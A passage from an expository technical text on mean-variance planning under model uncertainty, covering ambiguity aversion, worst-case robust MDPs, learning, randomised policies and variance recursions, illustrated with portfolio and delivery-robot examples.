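The split depends on which models the planner considers. A coin flip counts as chance for a planner that models coins as random, but as ignorance for one that models the physics of the throw. Researchers disagree about whether the distinction is meaningful. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, argue that the two measures follow from earlier modelling choices, such as how to score a prediction. Squared error leads to the two variances above, and logarithmic scoring leads to measures based on entropy. Their decomposition has a third term, the gap between the average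 model and the truth. A planner can compute the first two terms from its own models, but not the third. If all its models are wrong in the same way, the variance from model uncertainty will be small, but the plan may still fail.

### Two plans with the same variance

Suppose plan A yields a reward of 0 or 20 depending on a coin flip, and the coin is fair under every model. Plan B yields 0 for certain under one model and 20 for certain under another, and the planner thinks the two models are equally likely.

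| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 10 | 10 |
| Variance from chance | 100 | 0 |
| Variance from model uncertainty | 0 | 100 |
| Total variance | 100 | 100 |
| Variance of the average return over 100 runs | 1 | 100 |

The bottom row shows why the difference matters. Over n runs, separate coin flips partly cancel out, so the variance from chance in the average return is divided by n. The model is the same on every run, so a mistake about it doesn't cancel out, and Plan B will average exactly 0 or 20 however often the planner repeats it.

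The same thing happens with the delivery robot. Model uncertainty makes up about 17% of the variance of one trip through the park, but about 95% of the variance of the average over 100 trips.

On a single run, both plans have an even chance of 0 or 20, so the ordinary mean-variance objective gives them the same score for any λ. With λ = 0.02, for example, each scores 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 9.

The objective does separate them if the planner applies it to the total return over many runs. Under one fixed model, the total over n runs has a variance of nv, and its mean is nm. Dividing the score of the total by n gives a score per run of

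E[W] − (λ/2)E[Var(W|Θ)] − (nλ/2)Var(E[W|Θ]).

A planner that expects to use a plan n times, without revising it, should therefore penalise model uncertainty n times as heavily as chance.

### A separate penalty for model uncertainty

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Ruffino (2012), in *Alpha as Ambiguity*, propose a criterion with a second penalty:

E[W] − (λ/2)Var(W) − (θ/2)Var(E[W|Θ]).

The coefficient θ sets how much more the planner penalizes variance from model uncertainty than variance from chance. With λ = 0.02 and θ = 0.06, plan A still scores 9, because its expected return is 10 under every model. Plan B loses a further 0.03 × 100 = 3 and scores 6. With these values, an ordinary mean-variance planner that expects to repeat its plan four times would give the plans the same scores per run.

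Economists arrived at this criterion while trying to describe *ambiguity aversion*, the tendency to dislike uncertainty about which model is true more than known chances of the same size. Daniel Ellsberg gave the classic example in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No probability of drawing black fits both choices, because the first requires it to be below one third and the second requires it to be above.

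Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, describe such choices with two averages, one inside the other:

E[φ(E[u(W)|Θ])].

The inner average is the expected utility of the plan under one model. The function φ transforms this value, and the outer average weights each model by how likely the decision-maker thinks it is. If φ is a straight line, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave, a gain in expected utility under a good model does not make up for an equal loss under a bad one, and the decision-maker is averse to ambiguity. Klibanoff and colleagues give the example of a manager who asks several experts how likely a venture is to succeed and gets a different number from each. A planner with an *ensemble*, a set of models trained on the same task, is in a similar position.

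The criterion of Maccheroni and colleagues is an approximation to this model for small risks, and the derivation repeats the Arrow–Pratt argument at two levels. Under a single model, the plan is worth a sure amount of about

c = E[W|Θ] − (λ/2)Var(W|Θ).

The planner does not know the model, so c is itself uncertain. Let λ_v be the planner's aversion to that kind of uncertainty. Applying the same approximation again gives a value of E[c] − (λ_v/2)Var(c). The variance term inside c is already small, so its effect on Var(c) is negligible, and Var(c) is close to Var(E[W|Θ]). The plan is therefore worth about

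E[W] − (λ/2)E[Var(W|Θ)] − (λ_v/2)Var(E[W|Θ]).

The law of total variance turns this into the proposed criterion, with θ = λ_v − λ. An ambiguity-averse planner has λ_v > λ, so θ is positive.

The approximation is fairly good for plans A and B. If both levels use exponential utility, with coefficients 0.02 and 0.08, the exact values are 9.01 and 6.37.

The approximation also inherits the main defect of the mean-variance objective. In the exact model, a higher payoff never makes a plan worse, because u and φ both rise. In the approximation, raising a payoff W lowers the score once

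λ(W − E[W]) + θ(E[W|Θ] − E[W])

exceeds 1. For plan B's payoff of 20, the sum is 0.8. If θ were above 0.08, adding a bonus to that payoff would make the plan score worse. A penalty on model uncertainty therefore narrows the range in which the formula is safe to use.

In a portfolio, the extra penalty reduces the amount invested. For one uncertain asset with return r and a safe asset with return r_f, Maccheroni and colleagues find that the best share of the uncertain asset is

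w = E[r − r_f] / (λVar(r) + θVar(E[r|Θ])).

Suppose the asset has an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 20%, the safe asset returns 4%, and λ = 4. An investor with no aversion to ambiguity puts 37.5% in the asset. With θ = 12, the share falls to 32% if the investor's uncertainty about the expected return has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and to 21% if that standard deviation is 10 points. The share keeps falling as the uncertainty grows but never reaches zero.

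*A Robust Capital Asset Pricing Model* (Ruffino, 2014) gives the formula for many assets. The investor takes λ times the usual covariance matrix, adds θ times the covariance matrix of the *expected* returns across models, and then solves the problem as Markowitz did. The added matrix matters when one mistaken assumption would inflate the estimates for several assets at once, because spreading money among those assets gives little protection against the mistake.

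### Preparing for the worst model

An older, simpler approach uses no probabilities over models. The decision-maker lists the plausible models, scores each plan under its worst-case model, and picks the plan with the best score. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived this rule from axioms in 1989. Klibanoff and colleagues show that it is the limit of their own model as ambiguity aversion becomes infinite.

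With the mean-variance objective and λ = 0.02, the worst-case rule gives plan A a score of 9 and plan B a score of 0. Plan B would still score 0 if the planner thought its bad model had only one chance in a thousand of being true, whereas the criterion with two penalties would give it 19.96. Defenders of the worst-case rule can answer that a planner should leave such an unlikely model off the list, but then the choice of list determines how much the model affects the score, as probabilities and θ do elsewhere. Klibanoff and colleagues similarly object that a longer list may reflect less information or more caution, and the rule does not separate the two.

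Garlappi, Uppal and Wang (2007), in *Portfolio Selection with Parameter and Model Uncertainty*, apply the rule to investors who know expected returns only to within an estimation error. Suppose an investor estimates that a single asset's expected return is m above the safe rate, and considers any value within κ of m plausible. If the investor buys the asset, the worst plausible value is m − κ, so the best share is (m − κ)/(λσ²) when m is above κ. If the investor bets against it, the worst plausible value is m + κ. When κ exceeds the absolute value of m, both positions lose in the worst case, so the investor holds none of the asset.

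This condition is easy to meet. If κ is the half-width of a 95% confidence interval, an investor considering the asset above, with an estimated excess return of 6% and a standard deviation of 20%, would need about 43 years of returns before buying any of it.

Pham, Wei and Zhou (2018), in *Portfolio diversification and model uncertainty*, reach the same conclusion for investors who trade continuously. If the model is known and the safe return is zero, such an investor can raise the mean-variance score above their starting wealth by

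(e^(RT) − 1)/(2λ),

where T is the length of the investment and R = b′Σ⁻¹b combines the expected returns b with the covariance matrix Σ. The worst model is the one with the smallest R, and the investor should trade as if it were true. When the plausible expected returns include zero for every asset, the smallest R is zero, and an investor with so little confidence in the estimates holds no risky asset. Great uncertainty about correlations has a milder effect, and leaves the investor with one risky asset. *Robust Markowitz mean-variance portfolio selection under ambiguous covariance matrix* (2016) likewise found that when only the covariances are uncertain, the worst case is a single fixed covariance matrix.

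An investor who avoids all risk keeps the money in cash, and a planner that does the same falls back on a plan with a known result, which is often to do nothing. The delivery robot can fall back on the street. If it ignores variance from chance and plans for the lowest probability that a 95% lower confidence bound allows, it needs a record of nine open gates out of nine before it tries the park. A robot that maximises expected return, and initially treats every value of p as equally likely, needs two out of two. If every route were uncertain and the worst plausible return on each were negative, the worst-case robot would leave the parcel at the depot.

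Inaction is safe only when its result is known and tolerable. A robot that stops in the middle of a road, for example, is still taking a risk.

*Robust MDPs* extend the worst-case rule to sequences of decisions. The designer specifies a set P(s, a) of possible transition probabilities for each state s and action a, and the planner computes the value V(s) of each state from

V(s) = max over a of min over P in P(s, a) of { r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′)V(s′) },

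where the sum runs over possible next states s′. The equation is convenient because the planner can work backwards one step at a time. But it assumes that the worst transition probabilities can occur everywhere at once. Consider a route with ten gates, each open with an estimated probability of 0.95 and a lower bound of 0.85. The estimates give a 60% chance that all ten are open, while the lower bounds give 20%. It is unlikely that all ten estimates are too high by the full margin, unless they share a cause. Some worst-case sets amount to a penalty on the lower tail of the returns, such as conditional value at risk.

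There is some evidence that worst-case caution helps in finance. Garlappi and colleagues tested their method on a fund that divides its money among eight international stock indices. The method's portfolios fluctuated less over time than those of the standard mean-variance and Bayesian methods, and performed better on data not used to make the estimates. They also prove that in one special case, their portfolio is a blend of the ordinary mean-variance portfolio and the one with the least variance, so preparing for the worst is equivalent to giving less weight to unreliable estimates.

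### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian assigns a probability to every model and averages over them. On this view, plans A and B are the same gamble, an even chance of 0 or 20, and a rational agent should value them equally. The people in Ellsberg's example break Leonard Savage's *sure-thing principle*, which requires that outcomes shared by two options should not affect the choice between them. If the ball is yellow, the bets on red and on black both lose, while the other two bets both win. The two pairs of bets differ only in this shared result, so under the principle the preference should not reverse from one pair to the other.

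Breaking the principle can make a planner lose points for nothing. Suppose plan C yields 20 under the model where B yields 0, and 0 where B yields 20. With λ = 0.02 and θ = 0.06, B and C each score 6. Flipping a coin to choose between them scores 9 because, like plan A, it gives an even chance of 0 or 20 under either model. But if the coin selects B, the planner has a plan that scores 6, and it would give up as many as 3 points to flip again. It could keep giving up points for new flips without ever improving its prospects. A planner could commit in advance to accept the first flip, but it would then be following a plan that its criterion no longer ranks highest.

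*Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys the literature on beliefs that a Bayesian prior cannot express. A common argument is that a probability based on good evidence deserves more trust than a guess. Klibanoff and colleagues imagine a decision-maker whose best guess is that an expert has a 20% chance of being the best informed. This guess rests on much less evidence than a 20% chance in a lottery, so the decision-maker treats it with more caution. They concede that it is debatable whether rationality requires this caution, and claim only that many people would endorse it after reflection.

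A Bayesian can accept this modest defence as a description of psychology. A better set of axioms doesn't settle the matter either. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive the smooth model from axioms, including for a decision-maker who believes that enough data would reveal the true model. Their derivation answers the objection that bets on which model is right could never be settled, but it still requires weakening Savage's principle.

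For planners, there is a stronger reply that is consistent with Bayesian reasoning. A developer who installs the same planner in 1,000 robots, or runs one robot 1,000 times, is affected by the total return, not the return of a single run. If the developer is risk-averse about that total, the earlier calculation shows that the planner should apply a penalty of θ = (n − 1)λ to model uncertainty in each run. What looks like ambiguity aversion is then ordinary risk aversion about mistakes that all the runs share. Klibanoff and colleagues describe a study by Yoram Halevy and Vincent Feltkamp that explains Ellsberg's choices in a similar way, with people acting as if they faced two related draws from the urn. Those people are wrong because there is only one draw, but the developer does have many related runs.

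A positive θ could also roughly correct for a planner's overconfident probabilities. But a Bayesian would rather fix the probabilities, and the correction would make a planner with sound probabilities too cautious.

### When the planner can learn

The argument from repetition relied on the assumption that the planner never revises its plan. But a single run of plan B reveals which model is true, so the planner would then have good reason to revise.

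Suppose the planner has 100 runs. It tries B once, continues with B if it receives 20, and otherwise switches to A. Under the good model, it collects 2,000. Under the bad model, it collects nothing on the first run and an average of 10 on each of the other 99, for an average total of 990, which is 10 less than it would get from using A throughout. The expected total across both models is 1,495, compared with 1,000 from using A throughout.

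Both cautious approaches can reject B. A planner that maximises expected return under the worst model compares 990 with 1,000 and never tries B. The ordinary mean-variance objective, applied to the total, also ranks A higher whenever λ is above about 0.004, even with θ at zero. It penalises the large gap between the expected totals under the two models, even though that gap comes from a large gain. A planner that avoids B also never collects the data that would remove its uncertainty.

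Bäuerle and MacKay (2026), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Ambiguous Financial Markets with Learning*, are the first to solve the two-penalty problem for an investor who learns while trading. The investor does not know the stocks' average growth rate, but starts with a probability for each possible rate and updates these probabilities as prices move. Some earlier work restricted the investor to strategies that did not use information from prices.

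Their method replaces each variance with a minimum, since Var(W) is the smallest value of E[(W − b)²] over all numbers b. This turns the objective into ordinary expectations. They first find the best final wealth for given values of b, then choose those values to match the resulting means, and finally work out the trades that produce that wealth. The values of b come from a set of linear equations if the number of possible growth rates is finite, or from an integral equation if the rates cover a continuous range.

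The solution is the strategy of a Bayesian investor with no aversion to ambiguity, plus a hedge. With one stock, the hedge never increases the investment if the investor's expected final wealth rises with the growth rate. That condition held in all of Bäuerle and MacKay's numerical experiments.

In their main example, the stock grows at either 3% or 9% a year with equal probability, its volatility is 20%, and the investor starts with wealth of 1 and trades for three months. The table converts some of their results into λ and θ. As a rough check, the last column shows the variance for an investor who buys the amount that Maccheroni and colleagues' one-asset formula recommends and never trades again.

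| λ | θ | Variance of final wealth, with learning | Variance without trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.0056 | 0.0055 |
| 2 | 98 | 0.0035 | 0.0034 |
| 2 | 398 | 0.0013 | 0.0012 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 |

Doubling λ reduces the variance about as much as raising θ from 0 to 398. Bäuerle and MacKay conclude that aversion to market risk matters much more than aversion to ambiguity, but this depends on their example. Over three months, the stock's expected return differs by only 1.5 percentage points between the two growth rates, while chance gives the return a standard deviation of about 10 points. Model uncertainty therefore accounts for less than 1% of the variance, and a penalty on it has to be very large to have much effect.

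The close match between the last two columns also suggests that the investor learns very little in three months. Telling the two growth rates apart confidently would take decades of prices. Bäuerle and MacKay found similar results over a full year and with five possible growth rates. A planner may learn much faster. In plan B, all the variance comes from model uncertainty, and one trial removes it.

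Two other findings are more likely to carry over. The hedge is larger when prices are evidence against the growth rate the investor had thought more likely, so the effect of θ depends on the starting beliefs. When θ is very high, the investor's final wealth also falls if the stock does extremely well. A soaring price is evidence for the higher growth rate, and wealth earned in that case widens the gap between the models, so the investor avoids a large holding when the stock is performing best.

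Their investor can see prices without owning any stock, so an investor who holds back because of ambiguity still learns and can invest later. Many planners lack this advantage. The delivery robot, for example, can find out about the gate only by going to the park.

### Accounting for uncertainty without being averse to it

A planner can account for model uncertainty without penalizing it. *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (Sharma and Precup, 2026) presents a system that does this. Each model in an ensemble predicts the next state as a normal distribution. The system replaces these predictions with one normal distribution whose covariance is the average of the models' covariances plus the covariance of their means. This is the law of total variance again, applied to the next state instead of the return. The system then computes the expected value of the next state exactly,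 using a value function made up of bell-shaped peaks.

Uncertainty affects the system's choices only through that expectation, which it can raise or lower. Take a value function with a single peak of height 1 and width 1. An action certain to reach the peak has a value of 1. If the prediction is still centred on the peak but has a standard deviation of 2, the expected value falls to 0.45, because most of the possible next states are away from the peak. For an action whose predicted state is 3 units from the peak, the same uncertainty raises the value from 0.01 to 0.18, because some of the possible next states are now near the peak. A variance penalty would lower the uncertain action's score in both cases.

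The system also treats disagreement between models like noise, since it adds the two covariances before computing anything else. If value increases linearly with return, the system assigns plans A and B a value of 10 each.

Sharma and Precup tested the system on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum, and added random noise to its observations. They compared it with a version that used only the average prediction and ignored the covariance. On the cart task, the average-only version did about as well as a method with no model, while the full system earned higher returns and learned more steadily, and the gap grew with the noise. On the pendulum task, the full system also beat versions that estimated the expectation from 4 or 16 random samples. The tasks are small, and the added noise was normally distributed, as the models assume, so the results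 show what an accurate expectation can contribute under favourable conditions.

But an accurate expectation does not prevent model exploitation. Sharma and Precup warn that if the model is too optimistic about unfamiliar actions, computing the expectation exactly turns that optimism into a systematic bias. To avoid this, they evaluate the model only at combinations of states and actions that the system has tried.

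## How a sequence of decisions differs from a portfolio of assets

A planner usually carries out one course of action, so it cannot spread its risk over many assets as Markowitz's investor does. But its return builds up over many steps, and it can respond to what happens along the way. This gives it other ways to control variance, some of them undesirable.

### Holding a mixture and choosing at random

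An investor who splits their money equally between two uncorrelated assets, each with a mean return of 1 and a variance of 1, has a mean return of 1 and a variance of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. A planner with two plans of the same mean and variance can carry out only one. If it flips a coin to choose, its mean return and variance are both still 1, because it bears the full risk of whichever plan the coin selects.

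If the plans have different means, the coin adds risk of its own. Suppose the planner chooses plan 1 with probability p and plan 2 otherwise, and the plans have means m₁ and m₂ and variances v₁ and v₂. The law of total variance, applied to the choice of plan, gives

Var(W) = pv₁ + (1 − p)v₂ + p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₂)².

Piribauer, Sankur and Baier (2022), in *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem*, prove the same formula for mixtures of two policies in an MDP. If the plans score S₁ and S₂ on the mean-variance objective, the random choice scores

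pS₁ + (1 − p)S₂ − (λ/2)p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₂)².

Randomising never improves on the better of the two scores, because the first two terms add up to an average of those scores and the last term is never positive.

The proof extends to any number of plans. If the planner chooses plan i with probability p_i, the score is

Σp_i m_i − (λ/2)Σp_i(v_i + m_i²) + (λ/2)(Σp_i m_i)².

The first two sums are linear in the probabilities, and the last term is the square of a linear function, so the score is convex in the probabilities. It therefore reaches its maximum at a corner, where one plan has probability 1. An investor's score, however, is concave in the portfolio weights because it subtracts (λ/2)w′Σw, so a mix of assets can maximize it.

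A separate penalty on model uncertainty changes this result. Under any one model, the expected return of a random choice is the average of the plans' expected returns, weighted by the probabilities p of choosing each plan. Its variance across models is therefore p′Cp, where C is the covariance matrix of those expected returns. Portfolio variance has the same form, which is why a coin flip between plans B and C scored 9 when each plan alone scored 6. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2019), in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, prove more generally that for any ambiguity-averse risk measure that meets a mild continuity condition, there is a problem in which a random decision beats every fixed one.

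The benefit of choosing between the two plans by coin flip is questionable for a single robot, since it still follows only one of them. A large fleet benefits more if each robot flips its own coin. About half the robots will follow each plan, so the fleet's total return will depend much less on which model is true.

### A limit on variance instead of a penalty

A designer could also set a limit on variance and maximise expected return within it. This makes little difference for a portfolio, because an investor can reach the same portfolio with a suitable λ, but it can change which plan the planner chooses.

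*Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) gives an example in which a planner can raise its expected return by randomising between two actions. The safe action has a mean and variance of 0, the risky action has a mean and variance of 1, and the limit on variance is 1/2. A planner that cannot randomise has to choose the safe action, so its expected return is 0. If it chooses the risky action with probability p, its expected return is p and the expected square of its return is 2p, so its variance is 2p − p². This stays within the limit as long as p is at most 1 − √(1/2), so randomising can raise the expected return to about 0.29.

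No weight λ on the variance penalty would lead the planner to choose this policy. The risky action scores 1 − λ/2 and the safe action scores 0, so the planner always takes the risk if λ is below 2 and never takes it if λ is above 2. When λ is exactly 2, the two actions tie, and every mixture of them scores worse than either.

A penalty can also miss good plans that involve no randomising. Suppose there are three plans:

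- a safe plan with mean 0 and variance 0;
- a moderate plan with mean 1 and variance 2;
- a bold plan with mean 3 and variance 4.

If the limit on variance is 2, the moderate plan is the best choice, even when the planner may randomise. Under a penalty on variance, however, the moderate plan scores 1 − λ. It beats the safe plan only if λ is below 1, and it beats the bold plan, which scores 3 − 2λ, only if λ is above 2, so no value of λ selects it. Varying λ gives an investor every portfolio on the efficient frontier, but it can miss some of a planner's efficient plans.

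A limit on variance can still allow risky actions. In Mannor and Tsitsiklis's example, the random policy satisfies the limit only if the variance is computed before the planner randomises. After randomising, the planner takes an action with twice the permitted variance 29% of the time. A designer who wants every executed plan to be reasonably safe should apply the limit to each plan separately, which rules out that action.

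When randomising helps, it can be simple. In *Variance Constrained Markov Decision Process*, Kawai and Katoh (1987) studied a process that runs indefinitely, with a limit on the long-run variance of its reward per transition. They found that the best policy mixes at most two deterministic policies.

### What a planner can still diversify

A planner that controls several tasks at once is more like an investor. Suppose ten delivery robots each have one parcel to deliver. Each robot can take the street, which earns 18 points, or a park whose gate, as before, has been open three times out of three. Each trip through the park has an expected return of 19.2 and a variance of about 31.4, of which 26.1 comes from chance and 5.2 from uncertainty about the gate. The table compares four ways of sending all ten parcels through parks, assuming that gates in different parks are unrelated, that a gate's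 state changes independently from day to day, and that the planner does not revise its plan.

| How the parcels travel | Expected total | Variance of total | λ above which the street is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| All through one park on one day | 192 | 3,136 | 0.008 |
| Five through each of two parks | 192 | 1,568 | 0.015 |
| One a day through the same park | 192 | 784 | 0.031 |
| One through each of ten parks | 192 | 314 | 0.077 |

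The expected total is the same in every row, but the variance differs by a factor of ten. When all ten robots arrive at one gate on the same day, either they all get through or they all turn back. Spreading the trips over ten days averages out only the variance from chance, while spreading them over ten parks also averages out the variance from model uncertainty.

The planner can also divide the fleet between the street and a single park, as an investor divides money between a safe asset and a risky one. If n robots go through the park on the same day, the total score is

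180 + 1.2n − (λ/2) × 31.4n².

At λ = 0.01, the best choice is to send four robots through the park and six by the street.

These benefits depend on the gates being independent. If a flawed model overestimates shortcuts in general, sending robots to ten parks repeats the same mistake ten times.

Some resources can be divided even when there is only one task. Suppose a warehouse has to ship goods worth 100, and each of two routes has an independent 10% chance of losing whatever travels on it. Shipping everything on one route gives an expected value of 90 and a variance of 900. Splitting the goods equally between the routes keeps the expected value at 90 and halves the variance. The chance of losing everything falls from 10% to 1%, although the chance of losing something rises from 10% to 19%. A planner can divide money, fuel or working time in the same way, and Elbaz and colleagues' planner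 divides its search effort.

Spreading a decision over time is a less reliable way to reduce variance. It helps the delivery fleet because each day's luck is independent of the last. But a trader who sells a large holding gradually remains exposed to price changes until the last share is sold, so selling sooner reduces the variance.

### Covariance between steps

The return of a single plan also has parts, namely the rewards R₁, R₂ and so on that it collects at each step. The variance of their total is

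Var(ΣR_t) = ΣVar(R_t) + 2Σ Cov(R_s, R_t),

where the last sum covers every pair of different steps. This is Markowitz's formula with every weight equal to 1, and the covariances matter as much here as they do in a portfolio.

Suppose the first reward is +1 or −1, depending on a coin flip. If the second reward is always the opposite of the first, the total is always 0 and has no variance. If the second reward always equals the first, the total is +2 or −2, and its variance is 4. Each reward has a variance of 1, so the two variances add up to 2 in both cases.

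An investor usually takes the covariances between assets as given, but a planner helps determine the covariances between steps because it can choose later actions in response to earlier rewards.

In 1982, Matthew Sobel published a recursion for the variance of the discounted return under a fixed policy. Xia (2017), in *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, gives a full derivation. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s, and let r(s) be the reward there. The expected return satisfies

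V(s) = r(s) + γΣP(s′|s)V(s′),

where the sum runs over possible next states. The return from s is r(s) plus γ times the return from the next state. Once the next state s′ is known, the return therefore has mean r(s) + γV(s′) and variance γ²σ²(s′), where σ²(s′) is the variance of the return from s′. The law of total variance then gives

σ²(s) = γ²ΣP(s′|s)σ²(s′) + γ²Var(V(s′)).

The first term is the variance that will remain after the next step. The second is the variance that comes from not knowing which state is next. Xia notes that this equation has the same form as the one for expected return, but with a discount factor of γ² and a different reward, so computing the variance of a policy is about as easy as computing its mean.

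Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2017), in *Risk-averse Decision-making & Control*, present Sobel's recursion in terms of the expected square of the return, M(s):

M(s) = r(s)² + 2γr(s)ΣP(s′|s)V(s′) + γ²ΣP(s′|s)M(s′).

The variance is then M(s) − V(s)². The equations for V and M are jointly linear, which makes V and M easier to estimate from data. *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes* (2013) extends this approach to undiscounted tasks that end in a final state. *A Scheme for Dynamic Risk-Sensitive Sequential Decision Making* (2019) points out that the variance formula assumes a fixed reward in each state. If the reward is random, the formula must also include the reward's variance.

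As an example, consider a delivery van that earns 1 on a clear day and loses 1 on a congested day. Tomorrow's traffic is the same as today's with probability 0.9, and γ is 0.9. By symmetry, the expected return is v from a clear day and −v from a congested one, so

v = 1 + 0.9(0.9v − 0.1v) = 1 + 0.72v,

which gives v ≈ 3.57. From a clear day, the next state is worth 3.57 with probability 0.9 and −3.57 with probability 0.1, and this value has a variance of about 4.59. The variance of the return is the same from both states, so the recursion becomes

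σ² = 0.81(σ² + 4.59),

which gives σ² ≈ 19.6. If a fair coin decides the traffic on the first day, the uncertainty about the starting state adds v², or 12.8, for a total of 32.3.

The next table repeats the calculation for different probabilities that the traffic stays the same. In every row, a fair coin decides the first day's traffic, so each daily reward has mean 0 and variance 1.

| Probability of the same traffic tomorrow | Variance from a known first day | Variance from a random first day |
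|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19.6 | 32.3 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Good and bad days come in long runs in the first row and mostly alternate in the last. The variance of the return differs by a factor of nearly 40 between these two rows, even though the daily rewards are equally variable in every row.

Sobel's recursion evaluates a given policy but does not make it easy to find the best one. To maximise expected return, a planner can improve each later decision separately, because raising the expected return from a later state never lowers the overall expected return. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh point out that variance does not work this way, so reducing it from each later state can increase it overall. Suppose the next state is equally likely to be x or y. One policy returns exactly 0 from x and exactly 10 from y. Another returns 5 on average from either state, with a variance of 4.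 The first policy has less variance from each state, but with no discounting its overall variance is 25, compared with 4 for the second.

### Penalising the variance of single rewards

Some researchers avoid these difficulties by penalising variation in the individual rewards. The idea is not new: *Variance-Penalized Markov Decision Processes*, which Filar, Kallenberg and Lee published in 1989, penalises variability in the stream of rewards. In a recent version, Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, define *reward volatility* as the variance of a single reward R drawn from a random step of the process, with earlier steps more likely because of discounting. They prove that

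Var(W) ≤ Var(R)/(1 − γ)².

Keeping the volatility low therefore also limits the variance of the return. Volatility leaves out the covariances between steps, so it satisfies a linear equation like the one for expected return. This lets Bisi and colleagues adapt standard learning algorithms.

Because the measure omits covariances, it can be a poor guide to the variance of the return. The volatility of the van's rewards is 1 in every row of the table, so the bound is always 100, while the actual variance ranges from 0.9 to 32.3. A planner that penalises volatility would penalise alternating good and bad days as much as long runs of each, and the penalty would not fall if a risky reward were followed by its exact opposite.

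Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, show that the volatility measure can also penalise a plan that involves no chance at all. Their agent crosses a maze in which each step gives a reward of −1, except in one cell where the reward is random with an average of −1, and reaching the goal gives a fixed positive reward. A slightly longer path avoids the random cell, so its total return is certain. The measure still treats this path as risky because its rewards differ from step to step, and raising the goal reward from 10 to 20 raises the path's volatility from 10 to about 36.4.

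Penalizing variance can severely disrupt learning. One method for reducing volatility modifies each reward r to include the term −λr², where λ is the weight on variance. With a goal reward of 20 and λ = 0.1, this term is −40, and Luo and colleagues found that the change kept their agent from reaching the goal. They propose replacing variance with the *Gini deviation* of the total return, which is half the average absolute difference between two independent draws of the return. Doubling every reward doubles the Gini deviation but quadruples the variance.

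In *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning*, Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues (2026) keep the penalty on single rewards but compare each reward with the average for its own time step. A fixed sequence of rewards then has no penalty, however uneven it is. They tested the change on a trader who has to sell a million shares within five days. Selling quickly lowers the price, while selling slowly leaves more time for the market to move. With the older measure, the trader never sold everything at once, even at very high risk aversion, because an immediate sale puts most of the loss in the first step and makes the rewards uneven. With the new measure, the trader went from splitting the sale evenly over the five days to selling immediately as risk aversion increased.

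The new measure still ignores covariances, which Cacciamani and colleagues illustrate with a two-step problem. The planner chooses a number a, the first reward is normally distributed with mean a and variance a², and the second reward is 1 minus the first. The total is always 1, so the ordinary mean-variance objective gives every choice the same score. The older volatility measure is lowest at a = 1/4, a compromise between reducing the variance of each reward and making the two expected rewards equal. The new measure is lowest at a = 0.

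Whether the planner should care about single rewards or only their total depends on what the rewards stand for. Bisi and colleagues consider a trading firm that monitors its profits and losses every day, so a large loss is a problem even if a gain is certain to follow. They compare two fixed sequences of rewards with almost the same total, one of which includes a loss of 10. The variance of the total is zero for both, so a planner using the mean-variance objective chooses the sequence with the loss if its total is even slightly higher. Single steps also matter for a robot whose battery must never run out. But if only the total matters, as when rewards are points for the value of deliveries, penalizing variation in single rewards discourages useful hedging.

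### Policies that remember the reward so far

To maximise expected return in an MDP with a fixed number of steps, a planner needs only the current state and the time. Past rewards add the same amount to every option, so they do not affect which option is best. When variance matters, past rewards can affect the choice, because the effect of a later reward on the variance depends on what came before it.

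Mannor and Tsitsiklis use a two-step problem to show that remembering past rewards can let a planner earn more under a limit on variance. The planner can stop at once and receive nothing, or continue and receive a first reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. If it continues, it reaches the same state in either case and chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose the variance of the total must be zero. A planner that remembers the first reward can choose the opposite second reward, so its total is always 1. If the planner sees only the current state, it can't match its choice to the first reward and its total will vary if it continues, so it has to stop and receive nothing.

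The example also shows how memory can lead to waste. Always taking the second reward of 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, which is never worse than a certain 1 and is better half the time. The policy that remembers is therefore dominated, since it achieves zero variance by giving up a point whenever the first reward is good. A mean-variance planner with no fixed limit on variance will also give up that point once λ exceeds 4. Always taking the second reward has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores 1.5 − λ/8, which is then less than the certain 1.

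Mannor and Tsitsiklis warn that a planner that has been unexpectedly lucky may deliberately seek losses later to keep the variance small. Piribauer and colleagues prove a related result for tasks with no negative rewards. The best mean-variance policy keeps track of the accumulated reward up to a bound that depends on the task. Once the accumulated reward passes that bound, the policy minimizes the expected remaining reward.

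The reason is the limit found earlier. Once a payoff is more than 1/λ above the mean, raising it further lowers the score. If rewards are never negative, any reward a planner earns after passing this limit takes it further beyond. For example, suppose a robot's best policy earns an average of 150 points a day and λ is 0.077, which puts the limit at about 163. If a lucky morning brings its total above 163, the robot would do best to earn nothing for the rest of the day.

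This behaviour makes sense when consistency is valuable in itself. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give the example of a manufacturer that wants to deposit as much material as possible on a surface but also wants all the components to be alike. If the early stages deposit more than usual, it is reasonable to deposit less later. It is much less reasonable for a parcel-delivery robot to slow down in the afternoon because the morning went well, since its customers gain nothing from this.

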